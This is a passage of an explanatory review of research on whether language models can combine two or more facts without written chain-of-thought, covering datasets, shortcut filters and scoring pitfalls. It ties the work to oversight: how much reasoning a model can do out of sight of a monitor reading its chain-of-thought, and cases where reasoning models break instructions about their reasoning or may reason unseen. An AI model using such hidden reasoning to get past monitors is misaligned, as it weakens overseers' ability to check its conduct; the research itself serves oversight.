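However, the model may not have learned to reason. A document about Russ and Hay and three other couples contains four cities. A model that remembers which names appeared together and picks one of those cities at random will be right 25% of the time without connecting Russ to Hay. If the document is about Russ and Hay alone, the same method will be right every time. So neither 5% accuracy nor a better loss shows that the model combined two facts.

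The wrong answers would be more informative, because a model that relies on association alone should give wrong cities from Russ's document three times as often as the right one. If right answers are more common than that, the model has learned something about who is paired with whom. Balesni and colleagues did not make this comparison. One of them has since agreed that it would have been better to make it, and that success in this condition probably doesn't count as true reasoning.

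An outside researcher repeated the test with three other couples and got about 25%, apparently just because of a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training). Association alone would also give 25%, so the accuracy doesn't settle whether the researcher was right to take it as a sign of real two-hop reasoning. The difference from the published figure does show how unstable these results are, even though that figure was already an average over three seeds.

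### One invented fact and one real one

The most important positive result came from a fourth experiment, in which only one of the facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught a model, for example, that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, then asked it to say, without chain-of-thought, who created Kevin's favorite programming language. The model had learned who created Python in pretraining, but no pretraining text could have linked this Kevin to Guido van Rossum. The two facts never appeared together in fine-tuning, so the objection about shared documents does not apply.

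Over 17 datasets of this kind, direct accuracy averaged about 20% and varied widely with the types of bridge entity and answer. A model might get some questions right by always naming a famous programmer, but the comparison with shuffled answers controls for this, and models beat that baseline too. So the models were sometimes joining two facts learned separately. But they failed on most questions, and the researchers have since stressed that they did not mean to suggest that latent reasoning "just works".

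The fourth experiment also used different training settings from the first, so some of the improvement could have come from gentler training and not from the real fact. Balesni and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) about 13 times smaller than the one they had used for Llama 3 8B, and 20 passes through the data instead of one.

Balesni and colleagues built on *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). Feng and colleagues taught the open model OLMo-7b facts like "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested whether it could complete a sentence about the language spoken in John Doe's city. It could, but often only at certain learning rates. A failure at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can't combine the facts at all.

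### From a "curse" to "lessons"

Balesni and colleagues had first released their work in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*. The name recalls the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often can't state that B is A. The first version already reported that models could combine two facts they had seen together in one document or one prompt, but failed completely on facts they had learned separately. Two attempts to fix this failure by intervening inside the network did not work, and the models also did badly on many kinds of questions about the real world.

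Based on this, the first version suggested that latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited in current models. If so, it would be harder for a model to pursue a hidden goal without writing about it.

The experiment with Kevin contradicted the paper's central claim. The model had learned the two facts separately, about Kevin in fine-tuning and about Python in pretraining, but it could sometimes combine them. Balesni and colleagues marked the first version as outdated and reissued the paper in 2025 under its present title. They now conclude that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, but leave open how the ability changes with model size. They also warn researchers that a model may fail because the setup is artificial, and repeat the more familiar warning that it may succeed because it memorized the answers.

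None of this changed the results of the first experiment. The four models still fail on the invented chains, and the CoT gap is as large as it was in 2024. The mistake was to conclude from "these models can't silently join facts that they learned in this way" that "models can't silently join facts that they learned separately". A chain-of-thought control can't prevent this mistake. It can show that a model has the facts and understands the question, but because every question in the experiment was about facts from the same unusual kind of training, it couldn't show what would happen with any other kind.

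The reissued paper recommends that people who care about oversight spend less time on two-hop questions and instead test monitoring directly, by letting an agent attempt a task while another model reads its reasoning. This may go too far. Simple experiments can still reveal surprising differences between models and people, as those on the reversal curse did, and one messy result doesn't mean there are no more such differences to find. The researchers have granted this point and said they may have overreacted to their own unexpected results.

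### When invented facts combine

The revision left it unclear why a model can use an invented fact about Kevin but not two invented facts about Russ and Hay. The researchers have said they have no good explanation.

Feng and colleagues tested whether a newly learned fact can serve as the second hop as well as the first. For the second hop, they taught OLMo-7b that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. They ranked the right answer among all the answers in the dataset, with 0 as the best rank. Its average rank was a little over 9 without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it was 0 when the new fact came first and 1.8 when it came second. The model could clearly make some use of a new fact in either position, although ranking a short list is an easier test than producing the answer.

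In all these successes, the bridge entity was familiar. Models know Python and Tokyo well from pretraining, whereas Hay was as new as everything else in the chain. So the difficulty may be with new bridge entities rather than new facts in general. Balesni and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may have to see an entity in many facts, or in other two-hop questions, before it can use that entity without chain-of-thought. Neither team varied only the bridge entity, so this is still a guess.

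Johnston and colleagues offer a more exact account. Suppose f is a lookup that takes a person and a relation and returns another person. When a model writes out the steps, it can use the same lookup twice:

$$e_3 = f(f(e_1, r_1), r_2)$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the two relations, such as "spouse" and "birthplace". When it answers directly, the second lookup has to happen in later layers than the first, so a standard transformer may need two separate copies:

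$$e_3 = f_2(f_1(e_1, r_1), r_2)$$

Learning a fact by itself does not necessarily put it into both copies. A model should therefore be able to answer a new two-hop question directly only if training has already used the question's first fact as a first hop and its second fact as a second hop. Johnston and colleagues found this in their small models, which answered new combinations of facts that had appeared in the right positions during training, but failed whenever they had seen one of the facts only on its own. By this rule, the first experiment of Balesni and colleagues was bound to fail, because neither fact about Russ and Hay appeared in any two-hop training example.

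But the rule is too strict for larger models, since it also predicts that Kevin's fact should be useless. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern that fits Kevin's example better. An eight-layer transformer was trained on 40,000 invented facts, of which 5% never appeared in a two-hop example. After long training, the model could use one of these isolated facts as the first hop, provided that it had practiced the second fact as a second hop. It could never use an isolated fact as the second hop, whether or not the first fact was also isolated. The creator of Python has very likely come up as a second hop somewhere in pretraining, which would explain why Kevin's question was answerable and Russ's was not. The mayor of Tokyo example doesn't fit this pattern, because the new fact came second and the model could still use it. Rules from small transformers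 trained on symbols evidently apply only partly to pretrained language models.

The basic failure also occurs with more natural text. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* used English biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the pretraining text also included two-hop statements. When these statements left out the bridge entity, a small GPT-2 model could later directly answer 54% of new two-hop questions about those people, and a richer mixture of formats raised this to 76%. When every statement named the bridge entity, the model directly answered only 2%. Examples with the intermediate step written out therefore didn't improve direct answers by themselves, just as in the experiment with Russ and Hay. For people about whom the model had read only single facts, the score was 1–2% under all nine mixtures.

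The study concludes that such exposure is necessary for latent composition. This is too broad, because the model that learned about Kevin had never seen Kevin in a two-hop statement. In the biographies, both facts in each failing chain lacked exposure, so the study didn't test chains in which only one fact lacked it.

The order of training data can also cause models to fail. Feng and colleagues invented a rule that anyone who "daxes" Tokyo also "wugs" the tiger, with other animals for other cities, and taught it to models through examples about one group of people. They then taught the models which cities some new people dax. The models could usually work out which animals the new people wug if the original examples had given the facts before their implications or mixed the two together. The models did much worse when all the implications had come first, even though they had learned the original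 examples equally well.

A different architecture may remove much of the problem. Zhang and colleagues changed their transformer to pass its vectors through the same layers twice, so both hops can use a single copy of each fact. It then answered 84% of the questions that joined two isolated facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, report that a looped transformer answered almost none. The likely reason is that their test was harder. Zhang and colleagues isolated particular facts, so the bridge entity could still appear in other two-hop examples, while Zhang and Chen kept it out of all two-hop training, which was also Hay's situation.

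Zhang and Chen then built looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second pass in the same form as an input word, much as if the model had written the name down. Two of the three versions answered almost every question when training scored them only on the answer. When training scored them on every token, as in ordinary pretraining, their accuracy rose and later fell, even though they could still recall both facts. Testing such a model only at the end of training would show that it knew the facts but could not combine them directly, and would not reveal that it once could.

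## Experiments with facts learned in pretraining

Using facts from pretraining avoids the objection that the model learned them in an unusual way, as it did with the facts about Russ and Hay. But the experimenter usually can't see the pretraining documents, and some of them may contain the answer right next to the name used in the question.

As in the invented example of 1,000 questions, shortcuts raise the direct score much more than the CoT score. Suppose that a model can chain the facts directly on a share L of the questions, and that a shortcut gives it the answer on a share s, independently of whether it can chain them. Its direct accuracy is then

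$$D = L + s(1 - L)$$

Suppose the model combines the facts on 8% of questions (L = 8%) and answers 20% of the rest correctly by other means (s = 20%). Direct accuracy is then 26%, more than three times the rate at which the model combines facts. If the CoT score is 93%, the CoT gap is 67 points, compared with 85 if the model answered correctly only when it combined the facts.

### Associations and guesses

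Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, distinguish two kinds of shortcut. One is an association between the head entity and the answer. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended chain runs from Johansson to 1984 to the United States. But Johansson is American, and many documents mention both her and the country, so the model could answer correctly without recalling her birth year.

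Here the deletion test from Biran and colleagues would leave a nonsense prompt like "In Scarlett Johansson, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". If a model still completes it with "United States", it evidently doesn't need the year.

The other kind of shortcut is a guess based on the prompt's wording. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen 2 72B, an open model from Alibaba, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year the Norwegian actress Turid Balke was born. The model correctly answered Albert Einstein, who won in 1921. It gave the same answer when the prompt left out Balke and mentioned only "the year". Einstein is such a famous laureate that the words "Nobel Prize in Physics" were enough for the model to name him.

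A similar question was who won the Masters golf tournament in the year the writer Mario Cuenca Sandoval was born (1975). The model correctly answered Jack Nicklaus. It answered Tiger Woods when the prompt mentioned only "the year", so the question would have passed a check that used only this deletion. But when the prompt said "the person's birth year", with no name, the model answered Nicklaus again. Its reply to the full question was also suspicious because it went on to give the year incorrectly as 1966, when Nicklaus also won.

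### How SOCRATES filters its questions

The deletion test is a weak check for shortcuts based on associations, because a model may treat a nonsense sentence differently from a real question. Yang and colleagues instead looked for these shortcuts in the training text, and used this approach to build the SOCRATES dataset.

They took chains of facts from the public database Wikidata and removed those where the head and the answer have some other well-known connection. The question about Johansson would be removed, because Johansson was also born in the United States. They also removed chains where the name reveals the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does. To find these, they asked two small commercial models to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the chain if either guessed correctly.

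This left about 100,000 chains. Yang and colleagues then searched six public collections of training text, containing about 4.8 billion different documents, and removed every chain whose head and answer appear together in any document, under any of their listed names. About 32,000 chains remained. Most had a year as the bridge entity, so the researchers removed many of these, leaving 7,232 questions in the dataset.

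Companies like OpenAI don't publish their training text, so the 4.8 billion documents only approximate what a model was trained on. Yang and colleagues tested this approximation on the questions with a country as the bridge entity, where models did best. They used Google Search to find and remove questions whose head and answer appear together anywhere on the web. Only five models still had at least 30 usable questions, but their scores fell by just 3% or so of their previous value. Associations in documents outside the six collections therefore don't seem to explain the high scores.

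Models differ in which questions they can guess from the wording, so Yang and colleagues checked each model's answers separately for such guesses. They excluded a guessable question only if the model had also answered the full question correctly, so the SOCRATES results somewhat underestimate the models' latent reasoning ability.

### Results from 2024

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the strongest at the time, directly answered 8.4% and 7.6% of the questions whose component facts they knew. With CoT, GPT-4o answered 92.8%, so its CoT gap was 85 points. There were almost no questions that a model answered directly but missed with CoT.

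Larger models were only slightly better at answering directly. On questions whose facts both models knew, GPT-4o's direct answers scored 6.7 points higher than those of the smaller GPT-4o mini. CoT scores rose much more with model size.

To measure the filters' effect, Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts. Direct scores on this dataset were about three times as high, averaged over the models. If GPT-4o's direct score tripled, its gap would shrink from 85 points to about 70.

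Shortcuts are the obvious explanation for the threefold difference, but some of it could come from fame. Very famous people appear in documents with almost everything, so a filter that rejects a chain because of one shared document will mostly leave obscure people. A model may know an obscure person's birth year well enough to pass the single-hop check, yet recall it too weakly to use it without writing out its reasoning. Comparing filtered and unfiltered questions about equally famous people would separate the two effects.

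Yang and colleagues also studied OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers released its complete training text, in order, and 557 versions saved during training. The researchers therefore didn't need a stand-in for the training data. They found 110 chains where the model learned both facts at some point, never saw the head and the answer together, and showed no sign of guessing. The model answered 13 of the two-hop questions correctly at some point, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts.

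We would expect this if the model was combining the facts. But with 557 versions there were many chances for a fluke, and if the model learned the single facts early, most flukes would also come after it had learned them. The result is good evidence that a small model occasionally combines facts from pretraining, but it is not a reliable measure of how often.

### Countries, years and the average gap

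An overall score of 7.6% hides a huge difference between types of question:

| Bridge entity | Questions | GPT-4o, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Year | 6,975 | 5.7% | 6.7% |

(The other 91 questions go through a city or a university, too few for reliable scores.)

Without chain-of-thought (CoT), GPT-4o in 2024 could name the national anthem of the country where a little-known university is located, but usually couldn't name the winner of a Nobel Prize in the year a given person was born. CoT scores varied much less with the type of bridge entity.

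The average therefore depends mostly on how many questions of each type the dataset contains. If a share p of the questions go through a country and the rest through a year, GPT-4o's expected direct score is

$$D = 84.5\,p + 5.7\,(1-p)$$

in percent. The table below gives the results for a few values of p, assuming that the CoT score is 92.8% for both types:

| Share of country questions | Direct score | CoT gap |
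|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (SOCRATES) | 7.5% | 85 points |
| 50% | 45% | 48 points |
| 75% | 65% | 28 points |
| 100% | 84.5% | 8 points |

The same model can have a gap of 8 points or 85, depending on the mix of question types. The mix in SOCRATES is artificial. Country questions are rare because the document filter removed most of them, and the number of year questions depends on how many the researchers chose to keep. Yang and colleagues make this point and recommend reporting each type separately.

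Yang and colleagues suspect that countries are so much easier because models more often read country facts together during pretraining. That would fit the results with invented biographies, but they stress that nobody has tested this for real pretraining.

The difference could also have a simpler explanation, because the type of second fact changes along with the type of bridge entity. Of the 166 country questions, 123 ask for a national anthem, whereas most of the year questions ask for a prizewinner. The type of second fact could therefore matter as much as the type of bridge entity. The 84.5% is also based on at most 166 questions, so its margin of error is at least 5 points in each direction.

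### Compositional Celebrities under the same filter

About 75% of the questions in Compositional Celebrities, the dataset from Press and colleagues, have a country as the intermediate answer. A model that matched GPT-4o's scores on these questions and on the other type would get about 65% of that mix right without chain-of-thought. This is close to the roughly 60% that Press and colleagues found for the much weaker GPT-3 models, and far above GPT-4o's 7.6% on SOCRATES. The mix of questions alone could explain most of the apparent contradiction, although the two datasets also ask for different facts about each country.

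Shortcuts may explain some of the rest. Yang and colleagues searched one of the six collections and found that for 85% of the questions in Compositional Celebrities, the celebrity and the answer appear together in at least one document. The share was 100% for questions about capitals, 97% for calling codes, like the one for Frida Kahlo's birthplace, and only 21% for the country's name in Urdu.

The 85% is best read as the share of questions for which a shortcut can't be ruled out, not the share on which models used one. In another category where the share was 100%, the questions ask for the latitude of the celebrity's birthplace, rounded to a whole number. A number like 23 is bound to appear in some long article that mentions Kahlo, perhaps as a date or a page number, and this hardly teaches a model to connect the two. But Yang and colleagues searched only one collection and did not try every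 alternative name, so they will have missed some real associations. The 85% figure is a good reason not to rely on high direct scores from this dataset, but it can't be used to correct them.

### A broader set of real facts

Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 commercial and open models on real facts, using Biran and colleagues' questions about songs, companies and people. A typical question asks who founded a band's record label. They drew 1,500 questions at random for each model and kept those for which the model knew both facts. They ran both deletion tests and excluded any question that the model could still answer.

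The models did better with CoT than without it, though the gap may be narrower for larger models. Results again varied greatly by category. Many models answered no questions correctly in most categories without CoT, while most models answered some correctly in at least half of the categories with it. Some of the scores of zero could come from categories with only a handful of usable questions.

Balesni and colleagues did not search any training text, so a model could have memorized some answers from a document that states the whole chain of facts. The direct scores on real questions are therefore better treated as an upper limit on how often the models combined facts. The failures are more informative, because a model that fails has neither memorized the answer nor worked it out.

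### Greenblatt's number chains

Greenblatt's 2026 dataset uses questions that avoid most shortcuts. Each chain goes through a whole number, such as a person's age at death, an element's atomic number, or a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. That number then identifies something unrelated, such as another element, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

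Greenblatt did not check whether the head and the answer appear together in training text, and some document surely mentions both Tesla and radon. But Tesla's age at death has nothing to do with chemistry, so there is no reason to expect Tesla to appear with radon more often than with other elements. Shared documents are therefore much less of a problem here than with Johansson and the United States.

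Greenblatt also chose types of question with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and avoided phrases like "the 17th US president". Such phrases appear before "Andrew Johnson" so often that a model can read them almost as a name, which makes a question about the 17th president's birthday closer to one hop than two.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. On inspection, the remaining errors seemed to be the model's own and not faults in the questions. The direct scores were much lower, even for the best model:

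| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |

These scores are from before Greenblatt added filler to the prompt, which raised them. Opus 4 scored 5% on three hops, about what guessing could achieve, and every model was at or near chance on four hops.

It's tempting to subtract 46% from 96.8% and call the result a CoT gap of 51 points, but the two numbers belong to different models. Greenblatt measured the score with written reasoning on Opus 4.5, which was worse at answering directly than its predecessor Opus 4, let alone Gemini 3 Pro. (Greenblatt also had to work around Google's lack of an option to turn off Gemini's reasoning.)

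The 96.8% score shows that the questions are answerable, and Gemini 3 Pro would probably have scored high with written reasoning too. But Gemini may have known fewer of the facts. If it knew 95% of the single facts, independently, it would know both facts for only 90% of the two-hop questions, and its latent composability would be 51% rather than 46%.

That correction is small, but it could be much larger for an old model like GPT-4. Without single-hop scores for each model, we can't rule out that some of the improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro comes from more facts learned in pretraining.

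The choice of facts can change how two models compare. With filler, when Greenblatt kept only the better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, which cut Gemini's lead from 29 points to 1. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that this happened because Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, and the smaller set had no questions about them.

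### Leo Gao's prediction

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without CoT. To make this testable, Gao opened questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. One was whether by 2026 a language model could directly give the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. A harder version was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

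Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got the sum right in all 128 attempts. On the harder question, Gemini 3 Pro was right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that the prediction was wrong and that both questions should resolve to yes.

This is clearly right for the sum, but the sum doesn't need a bridge entity, because the model can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them. Greenblatt found that models were better at adding several facts than at chaining the same number of them. The harder question is a fairer test of chaining, because the model must have the total before it can look up the element. The case is weaker there, since only Gemini succeeded, and it needed filler to do so reliably. Even with filler, it got only 36% of similar questions right, so Gao's question was probably easier than most.

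As of September 2026, the matter was still unsettled on the website. Subramani found one of Gao's questions at 68%, months after it was due to close. Subramani also couldn't recall compelling evidence that any model before GPT-6 Astra had met the challenge.

### Four hops with four options

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, published a test in March 2026 with much higher direct scores on longer chains. It has 967 questions with four steps each, at least one of them mathematical, and people checked every question by hand. The model picks one of four answers:

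| Model | Direct | CoT | CoT gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% | 17.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% | 21.6 points |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% | 23.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% | 27.7 points |

Missing facts explain only some of the failures without CoT. Gu and colleagues also asked each of the four steps as a separate question. When the models got all four right, they still answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without CoT, and CoT added 21.9 points. When they got three of the four wrong, CoT added nothing, so written reasoning evidently helps little when a model lacks the facts.

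The multiple-choice format is probably the main reason that 60% on four hops is so much higher than Greenblatt's result, in which models were near chance. A model that guesses at random will score 25%, so the formula for shortcuts applies with s = 25%. A direct score of 60% then corresponds to working out the answer on about 47% of the questions, and a CoT score of 82% to about 76%. Guessing therefore shrinks the gap between CoT and direct answers from 29 points to 22.

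The answer options can also let a model skip steps. In one example, the chain runs from the play *Candida* to its author, Bernard Shaw, and then to his country, Ireland. The model must also calculate how many three-person committees a group of seven can form (35) and name the Irish party founded that many years before 1968. All four options are Irish parties, so the model can ignore Shaw and use only the arithmetic and the founding date of Fine Gael.

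When Gu and colleagues removed the options, GPT-5.4's direct score fell from 49% to 23%, partly because the scoring required the exact wording of the expected answer.

### Models released later in 2026

GPT-6 Astra has since surpassed Greenblatt's results. Subramani wrote 24 new questions and asked each at least 20 times, and Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every one. For questions that involve some fairly obscure facts, Subramani puts the limit for direct answers at roughly four to five hops for Astra and two to three for Sol.

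The most useful questions form a series, each adding a step to the start of the previous one. The shortest goes from Belgrade to the inventor its airport is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally to the element with that atomic number.

| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube (whose farthest-downstream capital is Belgrade) | 70% | 0% |
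| Ulm (on the Danube) | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birth city (Ulm) | 20% | 0% |

Astra's perfect score from Belgrade shows that it knows the facts at the end of the chain, so its failures on the longer versions must have another cause. Einstein's birthplace is hardly an obscure fact, yet adding it cut the score from 62% to 20%. This suggests that the length of the chain itself makes the question hard. (With 50 attempts each, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance.)

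The lowest nonzero scores may be partly luck. Most surnames have four to nine letters, which leaves only about six likely elements, so a model could sometimes guess correctly. Repeating one question 20 times shows how consistent a model is on that question, not how well it does on other chains of the same length.

Subramani reported no single-hop checks or CoT scores, so the results show that Astra is much better at answering directly, but not how large either model's CoT gap is or what caused the improvement. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that running the same layers again and making the model larger both add hidden computation.

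*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* has results on many more problems. On a lookup task with chains of different lengths, GPT-5.5 got 63% of the questions right and Astra got all of them right, including those with ten hops. This doesn't necessarily mean that Astra could combine ten facts from memory, because looking up an entry in a table in the prompt is much easier than recalling a fact. Greenblatt had already found that Opus 4.5 could answer two- and three-hop questions perfectly without CoT when the prompt contained a table for each hop and repeated the problem.

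Two-hop questions can also be misleading about how quickly the gap between CoT and direct answering is closing. A strong model with CoT already answers nearly all of them, so its CoT score can't rise much, and any progress in direct answering narrows the gap. On harder problems, both scores have room to grow. Ward and colleagues measured problems by how long they take a person, and estimated the length at which a model without CoT succeeds half the time. This length has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, and reached roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5. An earlier study of software tasks with CoT found a doubling time of 182 days. The two studies used different tasks, but if the rates are roughly comparable, the advantage of CoT was growing on long problems while it was shrinking on two-hop questions.

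## Keeping the two conditions comparable

Chat models tend to explain their answers even when not asked to. A model given the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Summer Olympics might reply that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the games that year. This reply states the bridge entity, 1984, before the answer, so counting it as a direct success raises the direct score and shrinks the CoT gap.

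### Keeping written steps out of direct answers

After trying several wordings by hand, Yang and colleagues found that a fill-in-the-blank task suppressed explanations best. They put a blank at the end of each question and told the model: "Write down only what goes in the blank. Do not explain your answer." In the chain-of-thought condition, they kept the blank but asked for an explanation and then the answer, each with its own label. The two conditions therefore use nearly the same task and differ mainly in whether the model may write more. However, unfinished sentences can prompt other unwanted responses. Some models, mostly Qwen 2 models without instruction training, completed them like multiple-choice quiz questions and listed several national anthems.

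Some models also ignored the instruction. Asked for the anthem of the country where a certain college is located, one replied, "The correct answer is India. The national anthem of India is Jana Gana Mana." Yang and colleagues therefore searched every correct reply for the bridge entity and dropped the question if the bridge came before the answer. Balesni and colleagues used a stricter rule, rejecting any reply that mentions the bridge. This can lower the direct score unnecessarily, because it rejects replies such as "Jana Gana Mana, the anthem of India", where "India" comes too late to have helped the model.

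A search for the bridge can also produce false matches and miss real mentions. If the bridge is Mexico and the answer is Mexico City, every correct answer contains the bridge. Yang and colleagues avoided this by leaving out chains in which one name is part of another. A search for "1984" will miss a reply that mentions "the year of the Los Angeles games".

There is no obvious way to score replies that fail the check. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, but writes the bridge first in 10 of those 30. Counting those 10 as errors gives a direct score of 20%, and dropping them gives 20 out of 90, or 22%. Neither score shows how the model would have done on those 10 if it had answered at once. If many replies fail the check, it would be better to change the prompt and ask again.

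Another defence is to limit the length of the reply. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared the two conditions on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Most direct answers were limited to 32 tokens, and replies with CoT to 2,048. Kurtulush argues that 32 tokens were enough for an answer because the models got 68–95% of the multiple-choice questions right under this limit. But those questions can be answered with a single letter. On a mathematics problem, a model that begins with an explanation may run out of tokens before it reaches the result.

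A 32-token limit is too long to prevent chain of thought on two-hop questions. "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing" takes only about 14 tokens. A limit short enough to block it would also cut off some long names. Token limits are therefore useful against long calculations, but they can't replace the search for the bridge entity.

Restricting the output to valid answers, as Balesni and colleagues did with their open models, blocks written steps completely. But it turns the task into a kind of multiple-choice question, so guesses are right more often. The restriction can also hide what the model would otherwise have written. If the valid answers are cities and the model's most likely first word was "The", the software discards it and picks the most likely city, which may have had a tiny probability.

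The restriction can't apply to the chain-of-thought condition, where the model has to write ordinary sentences. A model can therefore lose points with CoT by naming a city that isn't in the test, but not when answering directly. This favors the direct condition, but in the experiment with Russ and Hay, direct accuracy was still at chance, so the bias doesn't weaken the conclusion.

### Models that keep reasoning

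Many recent models are hybrids, which can either reason at length in a separate block of text before replying or skip that block. Switching the block off may not produce a direct-answer condition, because the model can still reason in its reply. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. With thinking switched off, its replies to competition mathematics problems averaged 4,062 tokens, compared with 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. On another set of problems, Qwen3-8B used words like "wait" and "hmm" 646 times, and the older model never did. A second language model, used as a judge, classified 92–100% of replies from three Qwen3 models with thinking off as containing reasoning.

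However, the sample prompt that Wang and colleagues print asks the model to reason step by step. If all their prompts did, the models reasoned partly because they were told to. We therefore can't infer that Qwen3 would ignore a request for a one-word answer. The result does show that the switch controls where a model reasons more than whether it reasons. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) similarly describes the "off" setting in released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking.

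Training can make this leakage worse. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, studied three hybrid models that had become better at competition mathematics with thinking switched off after further training in that mode. For each original model, they measured the average difference between its internal vectors with thinking on and with it off. Moving the trained models' vectors back along this direction, by as much as training had shifted them, removed 42–79% of the improvement. Moving the original models' vectors forward along it reproduced roughly the whole improvement without training. Much of the apparent improvement without reasoning therefore came from the models writing out their reasoning again. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, using changes to the weights and attention as well.

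The models in these studies could write long replies. But a model that may produce only a city name can't write out such reasoning, so this problem should be much less common in two-hop experiments with strict formats. Experimenters can check by reporting how long the direct replies were, since a model may still write out its reasoning in a condition labelled "direct".

Reply length doesn't show whether a model reasoned before answering if the experimenter can't see its reasoning text. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that reasoning models often break instructions about their reasoning, such as a word limit, even when their final answers follow the instructions. A one-word reply from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it answered immediately. Balesni and colleagues excluded reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, from their tests on real facts because they could not always suppress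 the reasoning. Excluding these models is the safest choice, but it leaves out many of the most capable models.

Gemini 3 Pro has no option to turn reasoning off. To include it, Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its reply, so that the model only had to continue with the answer. Greenblatt also put 20 worked examples in the prompt, which made Gemini reason much less often, and limited replies to 20 tokens. If a reply still came with reasoning, Greenblatt counted it as wrong.

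This last rule can make the score too low. If Gemini reasoned on 10% of the questions and would have answered half of those correctly without reasoning, the rule lowers its score by 5 points. Gemini also reasoned far more often with some prompts than with others, so differences in score between prompts can reflect how often it followed the instruction not to reason, as well as how well it answers without reasoning. Greenblatt left the Gemini models out of one graph for this reason.

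The score could also be too high. Greenblatt used Gemini through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, and Gemini may sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter passing the reasoning on. Greenblatt put the chance that something like this significantly inflated Gemini's scores at a bit less than 10%. Gemini was at or near chance on four-hop questions, which should have been easy with reasoning. The 20-token limit would also have made hidden reasoning much less useful, and raising the limit barely changed the results.

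The four-hop result allows a rough estimate of how much harm hidden reasoning could have done. Suppose that Gemini got 5% of the four-hop questions right, that every one of these successes came from hidden reasoning, and that it answers 95% correctly when it reasons. It then reasoned secretly on about 5.3% of the questions. If it did the same on two-hop questions, its score of 46% without filler should have been

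$$\frac{0.46 - 0.053 \times 0.95}{1 - 0.053} \approx 43\%$$

A correction of 3 points would not change any of Greenblatt's conclusions. But the estimate would be too low if 20 tokens were enough to reason through two hops but not four.

### When the format lowers the direct score

All these precautions make the direct-answer condition stranger, and a strange format can stop a model from showing what it can do. Greenblatt also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on sums of two facts, such as an element's atomic number plus somebody's age at death. With a bare prompt, the model got 64.7% right. With ten worked examples and the problem repeated five times, it got 85.7%. An experimenter who used only the bare prompt would have found a CoT gap 21 points larger. (The longer prompt may also have given the model more useful computation, so unfamiliarity need not explain the whole difference.)

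In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open models to solve mathematics, science and logic problems, answering either freely or in one of four formats, including JSON, which software can read easily. Accuracy usually fell when a format was requested. The request alone lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 6.6 points on average. Across the six models, one such request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and blocking invalid tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not solve the problem.

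Three newer commercial models, by contrast, lost almost nothing when the prompt only asked for a format. GPT-5.4-nano gained 13.5 points on logic puzzles when it answered in JSON, but lost 59 points on mathematics when software forced it to answer in XML. A prompt that works well for one model can therefore put another at a disadvantage, and blocking tokens occasionally lowers scores sharply.

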